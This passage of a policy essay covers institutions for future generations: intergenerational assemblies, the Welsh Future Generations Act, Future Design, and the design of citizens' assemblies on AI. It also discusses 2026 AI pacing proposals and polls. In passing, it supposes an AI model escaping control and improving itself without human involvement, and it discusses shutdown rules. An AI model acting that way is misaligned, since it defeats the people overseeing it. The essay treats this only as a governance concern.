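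The later assembly might judge carelessly or selfishly, so its own bonuses would depend on how a third assembly, another 30 years later, rated its work. Today's members would then have a reason to please people living 60 years from now, because the assembly judging them in 30 years would be trying to please those same people. In principle, the chain could continue indefinitely.

An appendix by the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when this would succeed. Let γ be how much an assembly member values paying a predecessor £1, compared with receiving £1 now. Let δ be the discount on a bonus due in 30 years, which covers impatience, the chance of dying first and the chance that parliament abolishes the scheme. The chain requires

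γ < 1 − δ.

Otherwise members would enjoy handing out undeserved bonuses more than they feared losing their own, and keeping them honest would require ever larger rewards.

Suppose members discount future money by 2% a year, have a 75% chance of living another 30 years, and think the scheme has a 1% chance of being abolished each year. To them, £1 received in 30 years is worth about 30p today, so the scheme is worthwhile only if they count giving a predecessor £1 as a loss of less than 30p. If the yearly chance of abolition is 5%, that limit falls to about 9p. The scheme therefore depends heavily on members' confidence that it will last.

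Even if the condition holds, assemblies could end up rewarding each other regardless of what they did. John thinks the norms of the office and the threat of abolition would discourage this. He acknowledges that nobody has tried anything like the scheme. He thinks it might extend politicians' horizons to between a hundred and a thousand years, but is very unlikely to extend them to a million.

An assembly that cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would usually leave its successors with the same evidence as an assembly that did nothing, because humanity would probably have survived either way. So later judges would have to assess its decisions based on the information it had at the time. John leaves open how much they should do this and how much they should judge by results.

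### The Welsh experiment

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the best-known law of this kind, requires public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to do as much as they can towards seven goals, such as a healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales. They must also meet present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. To do this, they must balance short-term and long-term needs, prevent problems, involve the public, work with others and check how one objective affects another. None of the seven goals mentions extinction, and the duties do not grow with the number of people who may live in the future.

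The decision people most often link to the Act concerned the Welsh Government's plan to build a £1.4 billion relief road for the M4 motorway south of Newport. According to CIHT's *Newport relief road scrapped by Welsh Government* (2019), the road would have run for 23 kilometres and crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland rich in wildlife. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, objected that the plan conflicted with the Act. *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reported that the government called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted". A planning inspector later recommended building the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused in June 2019. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed his decision in a statement that described the plan as a "short-term, 20th century solution".

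The Act probably helped the road's opponents by giving them an official ally and a legal argument, but the evidence does not show that it decided the outcome. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) quotes Drakeford as attaching "very significant weight" to the harm to protected sites on the Levels. But according to the decision letter quoted in Highways Magazine's *M4 relief road plans dropped*, the cabinet also found the cost unacceptable, given other demands on its budget, and that could have stopped the road without the Act. The decision also did not settle what the Act required. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that Howe had arranged a meeting with the government about fundamental differences in how they interpreted it.

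The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, called the Act's progress mixed in the latest official review, *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. Nearly 350 people took part in the committee's public engagement, and few knew much about the Act. The Auditor General had already found in Audit Wales' *Ten years on* (2025) that the Act was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. The Senedd's *"We must all do better" to support Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2021) describes an earlier committee's criticism of inconsistent leadership and slow cultural change.

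Witnesses disagreed most about enforcement. Environmental groups said nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The academic Caer Smyth thought some of its duties could support a court case, but they mostly concern procedure, so a judge might check whether a council had considered the long term but not whether it had reached the right conclusion. Some health and environment officials preferred the present system because they feared stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with mere compliance.

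To strengthen accountability, the committee asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner. The government currently funds the office that is supposed to criticise it, and an accounting problem stops the commissioner from carrying over money to pay for formal reviews. The office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee wants reforms in place before the 2030 election.

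### Declarations and new posts elsewhere

Schmidt and Barrett listed several proposals under consideration at the United Nations, including a declaration on future generations, a special envoy and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence. Member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The declaration is not legally binding and gives future people no chamber or vote. Since December 2024, the European Union has had a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef of Malta. The commission's president asked him to prepare a strategy on it, but he also covers youth, culture and sport.

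A declaration or a job title does not change what a finance ministry does, though it can give campaigners something to cite. *Protecting future people's future* argues that new laws and scattered institutions are not enough, and that all public authorities should take more responsibility for the future. The Welsh record supports this, since many organisations kept working as they had before, even under a law that bound most of the public sector.

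### Asking people to speak for the future

In Future Design, a method developed by Tatsuyoshi Saijo, an economist in Japan, and his colleagues, some of the people in a discussion speak as members of a future generation. In a laboratory test that Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues published in 2017, participants formed groups of three, with each group representing one generation. A group could take 3,600 yen, which reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group's options unchanged. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later generations. Among groups with this negotiator, 60% chose the sustainable second option, compared with 28% of groups without one.

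That is a large effect for a simple change. But the stakes were small, and everyone could see which option was better for later groups. A government deciding how far to restrict a new technology cannot be as certain what future people would prefer.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used the method in planning workshops, where some residents spoke as themselves and others as people living there in 2060. Those speaking for 2060 tended to favour more ambitious long-term projects. John also describes early survey results from Japanese researchers, in which parents asked to vote on behalf of their children chose a different party from their usual one in a sizable minority of cases. People seem to take such a role seriously. However, parents know the children they are representing, which would be impossible for someone representing residents of the year 3000.

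### Whether longtermist institutions would replace democracy

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions designed for the very long term can't be democratic. Their target is institutional longtermism, which Schmidt and Barrett define as the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects. Gregory and Maheshwari think even this moderate view leads to five requirements:

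1. *Permanence.* Some projects take decades, so voters must not be able to dissolve the institutions in charge of them.
2. *Irreversibility.* A surviving institution achieves little if later governments can overturn its decisions, so changing its core policies might require a 90% majority.
3. *Expert authority.* Most voters and politicians can't estimate long-term expected value, so specialists must have binding power.
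4. *Insulation.* Voters pay now for benefits they may never see, so elections and budget cuts must not affect the work.
5. *Priority for future people.* Future people may outnumber us enormously, so their interests must win when they conflict with ours.

Democracy has regular elections, laws that later majorities can reverse, officials who answer to the people living alongside them, and a future that remains open to political choice. Gregory and Maheshwari imagine replacing these features one at a time with longtermist ones and ask whether the result is still a democracy. They compare this to replacing a car's engine, wheels, steering and frame until it is no longer the same kind of machine. They accept that humanity's survival might justify the change, but say longtermists should admit what would be lost.

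The argument shows that a certain kind of longtermist state would be undemocratic, but not that Schmidt and Barrett's view requires such a state. A consideration can have significant weight without winning every conflict. A council can give significant weight to noise when it plans a road and still build the road. A commenter on the post similarly argues that a pure longtermist might like the five features, but longtermism doesn't require them. A pandemic programme that a simple majority could cancel would still save lives while it lasted.

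The commenter adds that longtermists have reason to leave decisions to future people, who will probably know more. Schmidt and Barrett similarly suggest making institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning, which would be impossible if nobody could reverse a mistake.

Existing and proposed bodies also lack most of the five features. Finland's committee consists of elected politicians. John's assembly would insulate its members from elections, as juries do, but it would consist of ordinary citizens and have mostly advisory powers, and ordinary legislation could repeal it.

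Gregory and Maheshwari could reply that bodies this weak achieve little. There is some support for this in Wales, where the committee wants a commissioner who can go to court after ten years of advice and encouragement. John's scheme also works only if members expect it to survive for decades, which gives its supporters a motive to entrench it. So there is pressure to create the institutions that Gregory and Maheshwari fear, even though longtermism does not logically require them. They concede that courts and central banks are already insulated from voters, and say the danger comes from extending such protection across many areas of policy. Anyone judging a package of reforms should therefore consider how much of government the whole package would put beyond the control of an ordinary majority, as well as the merits of each reform.

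Their own account of democracy also gives a reason to prevent extinction. An extinct population can't hold elections or reverse its predecessors' mistakes, and neither can people under a permanent tyranny. In *Representing future generations*, Thompson argues that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. On this view, a government can protect future people without guessing which policies they would like.

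Trusteeship supports special safeguards for irreversible acts, but it doesn't require a 90% majority, which would let just over a tenth of voters block a change forever. A law could instead require two successive parliaments, with an election between them, to approve such an act. Sweden uses this method to amend its constitution. A majority could then take an irreversible step only if it lasted through an election.

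### How to judge someone who speaks for the future

How a proxy is chosen affects whose values it brings to the work. Smith (2021), in *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?*, objects that most proposals for protecting future generations give more power to the existing political class. He would involve as many social groups as possible, especially those that politicians seldom hear, because people with different experiences notice different dangers. Choosing proxies by lottery keeps the powerful from appointing them, but whoever chooses the experts and sets the agenda still has influence.

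How a proxy claims to know what future people need also matters. It can reasonably assume that they will want clean water and no plagues, but it is much less clear whether they would accept constant surveillance in return for a lower risk of extinction. Talking to more people can improve the proxy's guesses, but it can't settle whether merely possible people have an interest in existing. A commissioner who accepts the total view will count the loss of 10^14 lives as a reason to prevent extinction, while one who holds a narrow person-affecting view will count only the people alive today. Since both could claim to speak for the future, a proxy should publish its assumptions about population ethics. Otherwise, it could present a contested moral view as the wishes of people who can't contradict it.

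Only living people can remove a proxy, and the rules for removal should depend on its power. An adviser needs protection from the ministers it criticises, such as a single fixed term, a budget set by parliament and dismissal only for misconduct. If the proxy can block laws, elected representatives also need a way to override it. A foundation that claims to act for future generations usually has a board that chooses its own members, and no outsider can dismiss them. That may be acceptable while the foundation is giving away money, but it has no special authority when it asks a government to impose burdens on the living.

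## Running a public deliberation on a dangerous technology

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary residents a say in a decision without their having to stand for election. Organisers invite people by lottery, adjust the group until it resembles the population, and give its members time to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want such assemblies to help decide policy on existential risk. An assembly's influence depends largely on choices its organisers make beforehand, above all what to ask it and who must respond to its recommendations.

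An early example of lay judgement comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory in 1976 for gene-splicing experiments that some biologists thought might release a dangerous organism. The city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a review board of residents from outside the field. After more than 100 hours of hearings and meetings, the board recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than federal guidelines required. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977. The city did not choose the board by lottery, but the board had two advantages that many later assemblies lacked. The riskier experiments could not start until it had finished, and the council awaiting its recommendations had the power to act on them.

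### Choose a question that is still open

A question is open if different answers would lead the sponsor to do different things. Before inviting participants, organisers can check this by asking the sponsor to write down what it would do after each possible answer. If the plans are all the same, the sponsor has already made the decision.

The question also has to have the right scope. In 2022 a British citizens' jury of 21 people with experience of genetic conditions spent four days on genome editing. They discussed whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen voted yes. The result was clear, but it committed jurors to little, because someone who wanted a cautious review and someone who wanted clinics to start treating patients could both vote yes.

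France's climate convention of 2019–20 had a much broader task. Its 150 members looked for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, and they produced 149 proposals. But the government had already set the target, so even members who thought 40% was far too little or too much were asked how to meet it fairly, not what it should be.

An assembly on AI could usefully discuss how much risk of a catastrophe a company may impose on the public in return for releasing a system sooner. "How should the country regulate AI?" is too broad for a few weekends, and the format of safety reports is too narrow to need an assembly. Organisers should worry if members keep asking whether anyone should build the technology at all and the moderator keeps ruling the question out without giving a reason.

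### Draw the sample

Typically, only 2 to 5% of people invited accept, according to an estimate cited in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?* (Revel, 2023). Filling 100 seats therefore takes 2,000 to 5,000 invitations, and far more if organisers want to choose among the volunteers. Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households and selected 110 members from the roughly 1,750 people who volunteered.

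Volunteers can differ greatly from the people who refuse. Suppose a tenth of the public is very worried about AI and accepts one invitation in ten, while everyone else accepts one in forty. The very worried would then make up 31% of the volunteers. Organisers correct for this with quotas, usually for characteristics such as age, education and region. Climate Assembly UK also had a quota for how concerned people were about climate change, which kept seats for the unconcerned. An assembly on AI would need a similar quota for concern about AI.

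Quotas give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others. Revel describes algorithms that limit this unfairness by filling the quotas while making the least likely volunteer's chance of selection as high as possible. The choice of quotas can still become political, since somebody has to decide which differences between people matter.

An assembly's size also matters. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a random assembly of 100 contains none of its members is 0.99^100, or 37%. The assembly needs 299 members to bring that chance below 5%. A quota can guarantee the group a seat, but one person can't show how much its members disagree. Close votes in small assemblies are also hard to interpret. If 55% of the public supports a measure, a perfectly random assembly of 101 has a 16% chance of starting with a majority against it.

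In a global assembly of 100, each member represents about 80 million people, and only about 20 countries have that many. The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change, gave 18 of its 100 seats to India and 18 to China. In a random draw, Iceland would have about a 1 in 200 chance of getting a seat.

Few people will ever serve, even where assemblies are permanent. Revel estimates that for a Belgian body that fills 29 seats from 76,000 citizens every year and a half, a resident's lifetime chance of selection is below 2.3%. Nearly everyone else has to accept the advice of strangers they did not elect. They have more reason to do so if the organisers publish how many people they invited, how many refused, what quotas they used and what members believed at the start. A report that claims a perfect balance of ages and sexes but omits members' opinions deserves suspicion.

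### Balance the evidence

An organiser who tries to balance the evidence on AI by inviting one speaker worried about extinction and another worried about present harms, such as discrimination, would mislead participants. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that these supposed camps overlap and disagree internally, and that many people belong to neither. Experts also disagree about whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, whether those companies benefit from talk of existential risk, and how far anyone can steer a technology once countries are racing to build it. Someone could think AI is extremely dangerous and still believe that the companies exploit this fear.

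Two opposed speakers can also divide members into opposing groups. Bristow and colleagues value what they call "surprising validators", people who unexpectedly agree with a side. Examples would be an AI engineer who wants a ban or a civil-rights lawyer who opposes one.

The evidence should cover moral views as well as facts. If a briefing paper compares policies only by expected lives saved, including all future lives, it relies on something close to the total view, and the members haven't been told. The assembly could instead see the same policy scored under several views and hear from people who reject scoring altogether. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses. If a single organisation has picked every speaker and written every handout, the evidence is probably not balanced, even if each talk sounds fair.

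The Odyssean Institute, a think tank, proposes joining expert forecasting to an assembly in three stages:

1. Experts scan the horizon for emerging dangers, estimating and discussing them under rules designed to reduce groupthink.
2. About 100 citizens chosen by lottery set out their values, the solutions they can imagine and what they are unsure about.
3. Analysts simulate many possible futures to find policies that do acceptably well by the citizens' criteria in most of them. The citizens revise these policies and make the final recommendations.

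The institute would have the citizens deliberate on their own before seeing the experts' findings, so that the experts do not set the agenda. This would help people think about dangers nobody has experienced. But hardly any of the citizens could check the simulations, so whoever built them could steer the result. Using two independent teams of modellers would reduce that risk. So far, the evidence for the proposal comes mainly from cases where its parts were used separately, such as the Dutch use of similar modelling to plan flood defences.

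### Deliberate and record disagreement

Organisers then decide how long members talk, how large the groups are and who helps them. Trained facilitators and groups of about eight make it harder for a few confident people to dominate, but the quality of discussion still varies. Europolis, a three-day event in 2009, brought together voters from across the European Union. Marlène Gerber and colleagues found that almost 30% of the participants they studied both gave a sophisticated reason for their views and listened respectfully. That is more than many people would expect, but still a minority. Organisers can check the quality of discussion by asking members at the end to state the best argument against their own position.

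Assemblies do not have to reach consensus, and organisers who push for it can hide what they were supposed to find out. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which people compared pairs of images of public spaces to help train an image generator. Many answers were neutral, which might mean that the images showed too little, that their strengths balanced out or that people disagreed. The training method, however, needed a winner in each pair.

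An assembly's report can preserve such differences by including the full count of votes and abstentions and an account written by the minority. In the embryo-editing jury, the reasons of the four who voted no could matter more to a legislator drafting safeguards than those of the 17 who voted yes. A report with one recommendation and no recorded dissent suggests that someone edited out the disagreement.

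### Vote

Organisers should announce the voting rule before anyone knows who would benefit from it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) tested a system in which a jury of simulated people, with values attributed to the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, votes on an AI model's possible responses. Both the jury's make-up and the voting rule could substantially affect which response won. Simulated people are weak evidence of how real people would behave, but the same mathematics of voting applies to a real deliberation.

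Near-duplicate options can split the vote and change which option wins. Suppose 40 members of an assembly want no new limits on AI, 35 want a government agency to license advanced systems and 25 want an independent board to license them. If each member votes for only one option and the option with the most votes wins, "no new limits" wins, although 60 members want licensing. Under ranked-choice voting, licensing by the agency would win by 60 to 40, provided the board's supporters rank the agency second. A sponsor who dislikes licensing could defeat it under the first rule by offering several versions of it. If the winner changes when organisers merge two similar options, they should report both results.

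### Bind a named person to answer

Mushkani distinguishes several kinds of power that sponsors tend to call "participation". Consultation lets people speak, co-design lets them influence the categories, and delegated authority gives them a defined decision to make. A veto or pause right lets them stop something under stated conditions. Under a right of appeal, a named decision-maker must respond to objections, and under binding review, nothing proceeds until the review is complete. Consultation and most co-design are advisory, while the other powers give participants some authority.

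| Process | Members | Duty to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 citizens and a judge as chair | The government had to answer each recommendation in parliament | A referendum in 2018, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 citizens | The president promised to pass on proposals "without filter" | Ministers rejected or weakened many; members rated the response 3.3 out of 10 |
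| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | None | A declaration presented at the UN climate conference |
| British jury on embryo editing, 2022 | 21 people with experience of genetic conditions | None | Advice to consider changing the law |

The French convention had more members than the Irish one, and the president himself promised to pass on its proposals unchanged, yet its members ended up disappointed. The promise was unrealistic because parliament was entitled to amend the proposals. In Ireland, a minister could reject a recommendation but had to do so in public, a more modest duty that was easier to enforce.

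An assembly on a dangerous technology usually shouldn't have the final say, because voters can't remove its members, but it can reasonably have the power to delay a decision. For example, a law could require the responsible minister to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, and forbid a regulator to license a new class of laboratory until the minister had done so. When an assembly reports to "policymakers" or "the industry", probably nobody will reply, because no particular person has to.

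### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted more people than most assemblies do, but on narrower questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

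A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

This was an achievement because it showed that a company can build public opinions into a working model without making it less capable. But the participants voted separately, without discussing the rules or hearing from experts. They were also choosing rules for a kind of product that Anthropic had already decided to build, and the company remained free to ignore the result.

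OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it compared the views of about 1,000 people in various countries with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It revised some passages where the two differed, but OpenAI decided which differences justified a revision.

Mushkani's image-generator case helps explain how a sponsor can collect many opinions and stay in control. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts that mattered to them in public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity, and the project then gathered 37,710 image comparisons. People preferred the resulting model to the original more often than not. Yet "safety" could mean good lighting to one resident and fewer police to another, and once it had become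 a single label, participants could only vote on which image looked safer.

Mushkani calls this narrowing "ontological flattening". Any large system has to simplify, and Mushkani accepts simplification if people can see the alternatives and later revise the categories. The paper's checklist for auditing such projects has not yet been shown to improve decisions, but it provides a useful way to test AI companies' consultations by asking whether participants could have changed the question, stopped the release or made a named executive reply. Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects mostly could not do these things.

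*Principles for the AGI Race* proposes that developers get the broadest and most legitimate backing they can for their decisions "under the circumstances". One reader replied that they wanted to agree but were unsure. The phrase "under the circumstances" is a reason for doubt, because a company in a race can always say that nothing broader was possible.

### The 2026 proposals to slow or ban advanced AI

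In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. In the text thezvi reproduces, the signatories asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow down if necessary.

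In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause, because he thinks AI has great benefits, companies can build it safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from legislation:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
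- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public
- independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is more drastic. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A November article in *Reason* magazine objected that the bill would criminalise existing AI.

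None of these proposals came from a public deliberation. The letter's signatories know the technology well, but they work for the companies they want governments to help slow down, and those companies gain or lose depending on the rules. Amodei is in a similar position. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The bill's sponsors have the best democratic claim, since voters elected them and can remove them. But Vermont and one Texas district contain well under 1% of Americans, and nobody outside the United States can vote for either sponsor.

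In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading laboratories to coordinate the pace of development themselves. That might be quicker than legislation, but it would let a handful of companies decide what pace is safe for everyone.

Each proposal raises questions that an assembly could usefully answer. The employees' letter raises the questions of what should trigger a slowdown and who may call for one, which are still open because the tools do not yet exist. Amodei's plan raises the questions of what counts as an "unacceptable risk" and how long companies should wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14. Once engineers have explained what tests fit into each period, citizens can say how much remaining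 danger they would accept.

An assembly could consider what conditions would have to be met before Congress lifted the ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* quotes an earlier statement, with over 50,000 signatories, that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The quoted text doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in. A petition, a poll, an assembly and a referendum could each produce a different result, so Congress would need to choose the test in advance.

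A congressional committee could put all three questions to an assembly of about 300 people. The assembly would need quotas for level of worry about AI as well as for age and region. It would also need witnesses from outside the companies, including workers and people who think the focus on extinction is mistaken. The committee's chair could agree to respond to each recommendation before the committee votes on a bill.

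### What polls show

Polls are the main evidence of what Americans think about the pace of AI, and their wording matters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option. For a later poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, the answers reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) leave almost no room for undecided people. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how the pace compared with people's expectations, while Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel".

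| Poll of US adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The pace at which AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Whether the pace is faster than expected | Faster 51%, as expected 38%, not as fast 8% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | More concerned than excited 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |
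| Ortutay and Sanders on AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace at which AI is developing | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Almost the same majority said yes to both questions about whether the pace is too fast, so that finding looks solid. More people were content with the pace when hardly anyone was recorded as unsure, which suggests that some of them have no settled view. Quinnipiac's 51% measures surprise rather than disapproval, since people can be surprised by fast progress and still be pleased with it.

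Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the figures were 76% and 54% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). President Trump had opposed a slowdown between the two polls, but different pollsters asked the questions, so part of the change may come from their methods. The September poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points overall, with a larger margin for each party alone.

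Congress can't infer which remedy people want from their discontent with the pace of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. That seems closer to Amodei's position than to a general pause, though people might still support a ban limited to superintelligence. The questions about pace also leave out trade-offs, so a respondent who answers "too fast" has not said whether they would accept a later cancer treatment, a smaller pension fund or a Chinese lead in return for slower development. An assembly can put these trade-offs to people and give them time to answer.

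The September poll also gives a possible reason to hold an assembly. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either one. A randomly chosen group has no party to protect, though its members still have party loyalties.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Assemblies cost much more than polls but much less than most government programmes. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or less than £5,000 per member, and the French convention cost over €5 million. Even the French convention's cost is a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving granted for technical AI safety in 2025. Not paying members would save money but exclude people who can't afford to miss work. Mushkani says a fair process requires, among other things, compensation, translation and access for disabled people.

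Speed is a more serious problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the biggest AI companies. The French convention took about nine months, and a question about a particular model could easily become irrelevant in that time.

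Some public processes have been much faster. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people, then convened about 450 of them online for a day to discuss scam advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. Parliament passed a law against such fraud in July. The ministry already wanted to act, so the meeting may have shaped the law without causing it. According to Stanton, Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A delay of that length would leave time for a short jury.

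An assembly is too slow to respond to a model that is already escaping control, but it can set the rules for such an emergency in advance, including who may shut a system down and when that power expires. A standing panel that replaces some of its members every few months could reconsider those rules as the technology changes, without recruiting a whole new group each time.

An assembly of 100 people should not see the recipe for a pathogen or the security plans that protect a powerful model. But its members don't need those details to decide what level of danger is tolerable, just as the Cambridge residents judged laboratory safeguards without becoming biologists. Under Amodei's plan, companies would share sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators, who could brief an assembly on their conclusions. This works less well when the dispute is about the secret evidence itself,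 because members would have to trust the evaluators. In that case, they should at least hear from two evaluators who disagree.

### Manipulation and international competition

A company can't easily lobby assembly members in advance, because nobody knows who they are until shortly before they meet, and members don't need campaign donations. The people who draft the question, choose the speakers or group the options are much easier to influence. An AI company has a strong interest in influencing them, as does an advocacy group that has already decided on a ban. If either pays for the assembly, a separate body should run it, with both critics and supporters of the technology on its board. Publishing the briefing papers, the speakers' funding and every rejected version of the question lets outsiders look for bias.

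Even a well-run assembly could fail because of international competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, though each would lose ground by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The employees who signed the July letter said that countries face the same pressure. Citizens in one country can restrain only the companies their government has power over.

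Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tight controls on chip exports to China, blocks on remote access to data centres and better protection of companies' secrets. This could preserve an American lead for a while, but it would also give China less reason to cooperate. The public seems less preoccupied with the race than the government is. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half say the same about competing with China, though the poll did not require respondents to choose between the two.

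Parallel assemblies in several countries could show whether their citizens would accept the same limits. China has some experience with public deliberation. In 2005, officials in the township of Zeguo had a random sample of residents rank 30 building projects, then funded the most popular. But the Chinese government might not allow an honest discussion of national AI policy, which is far more sensitive than a township budget. An American assembly should therefore vote twice, once on the limits it would want if China accepted the same ones and inspectors could check compliance, and once on the limits it would want if China refused.
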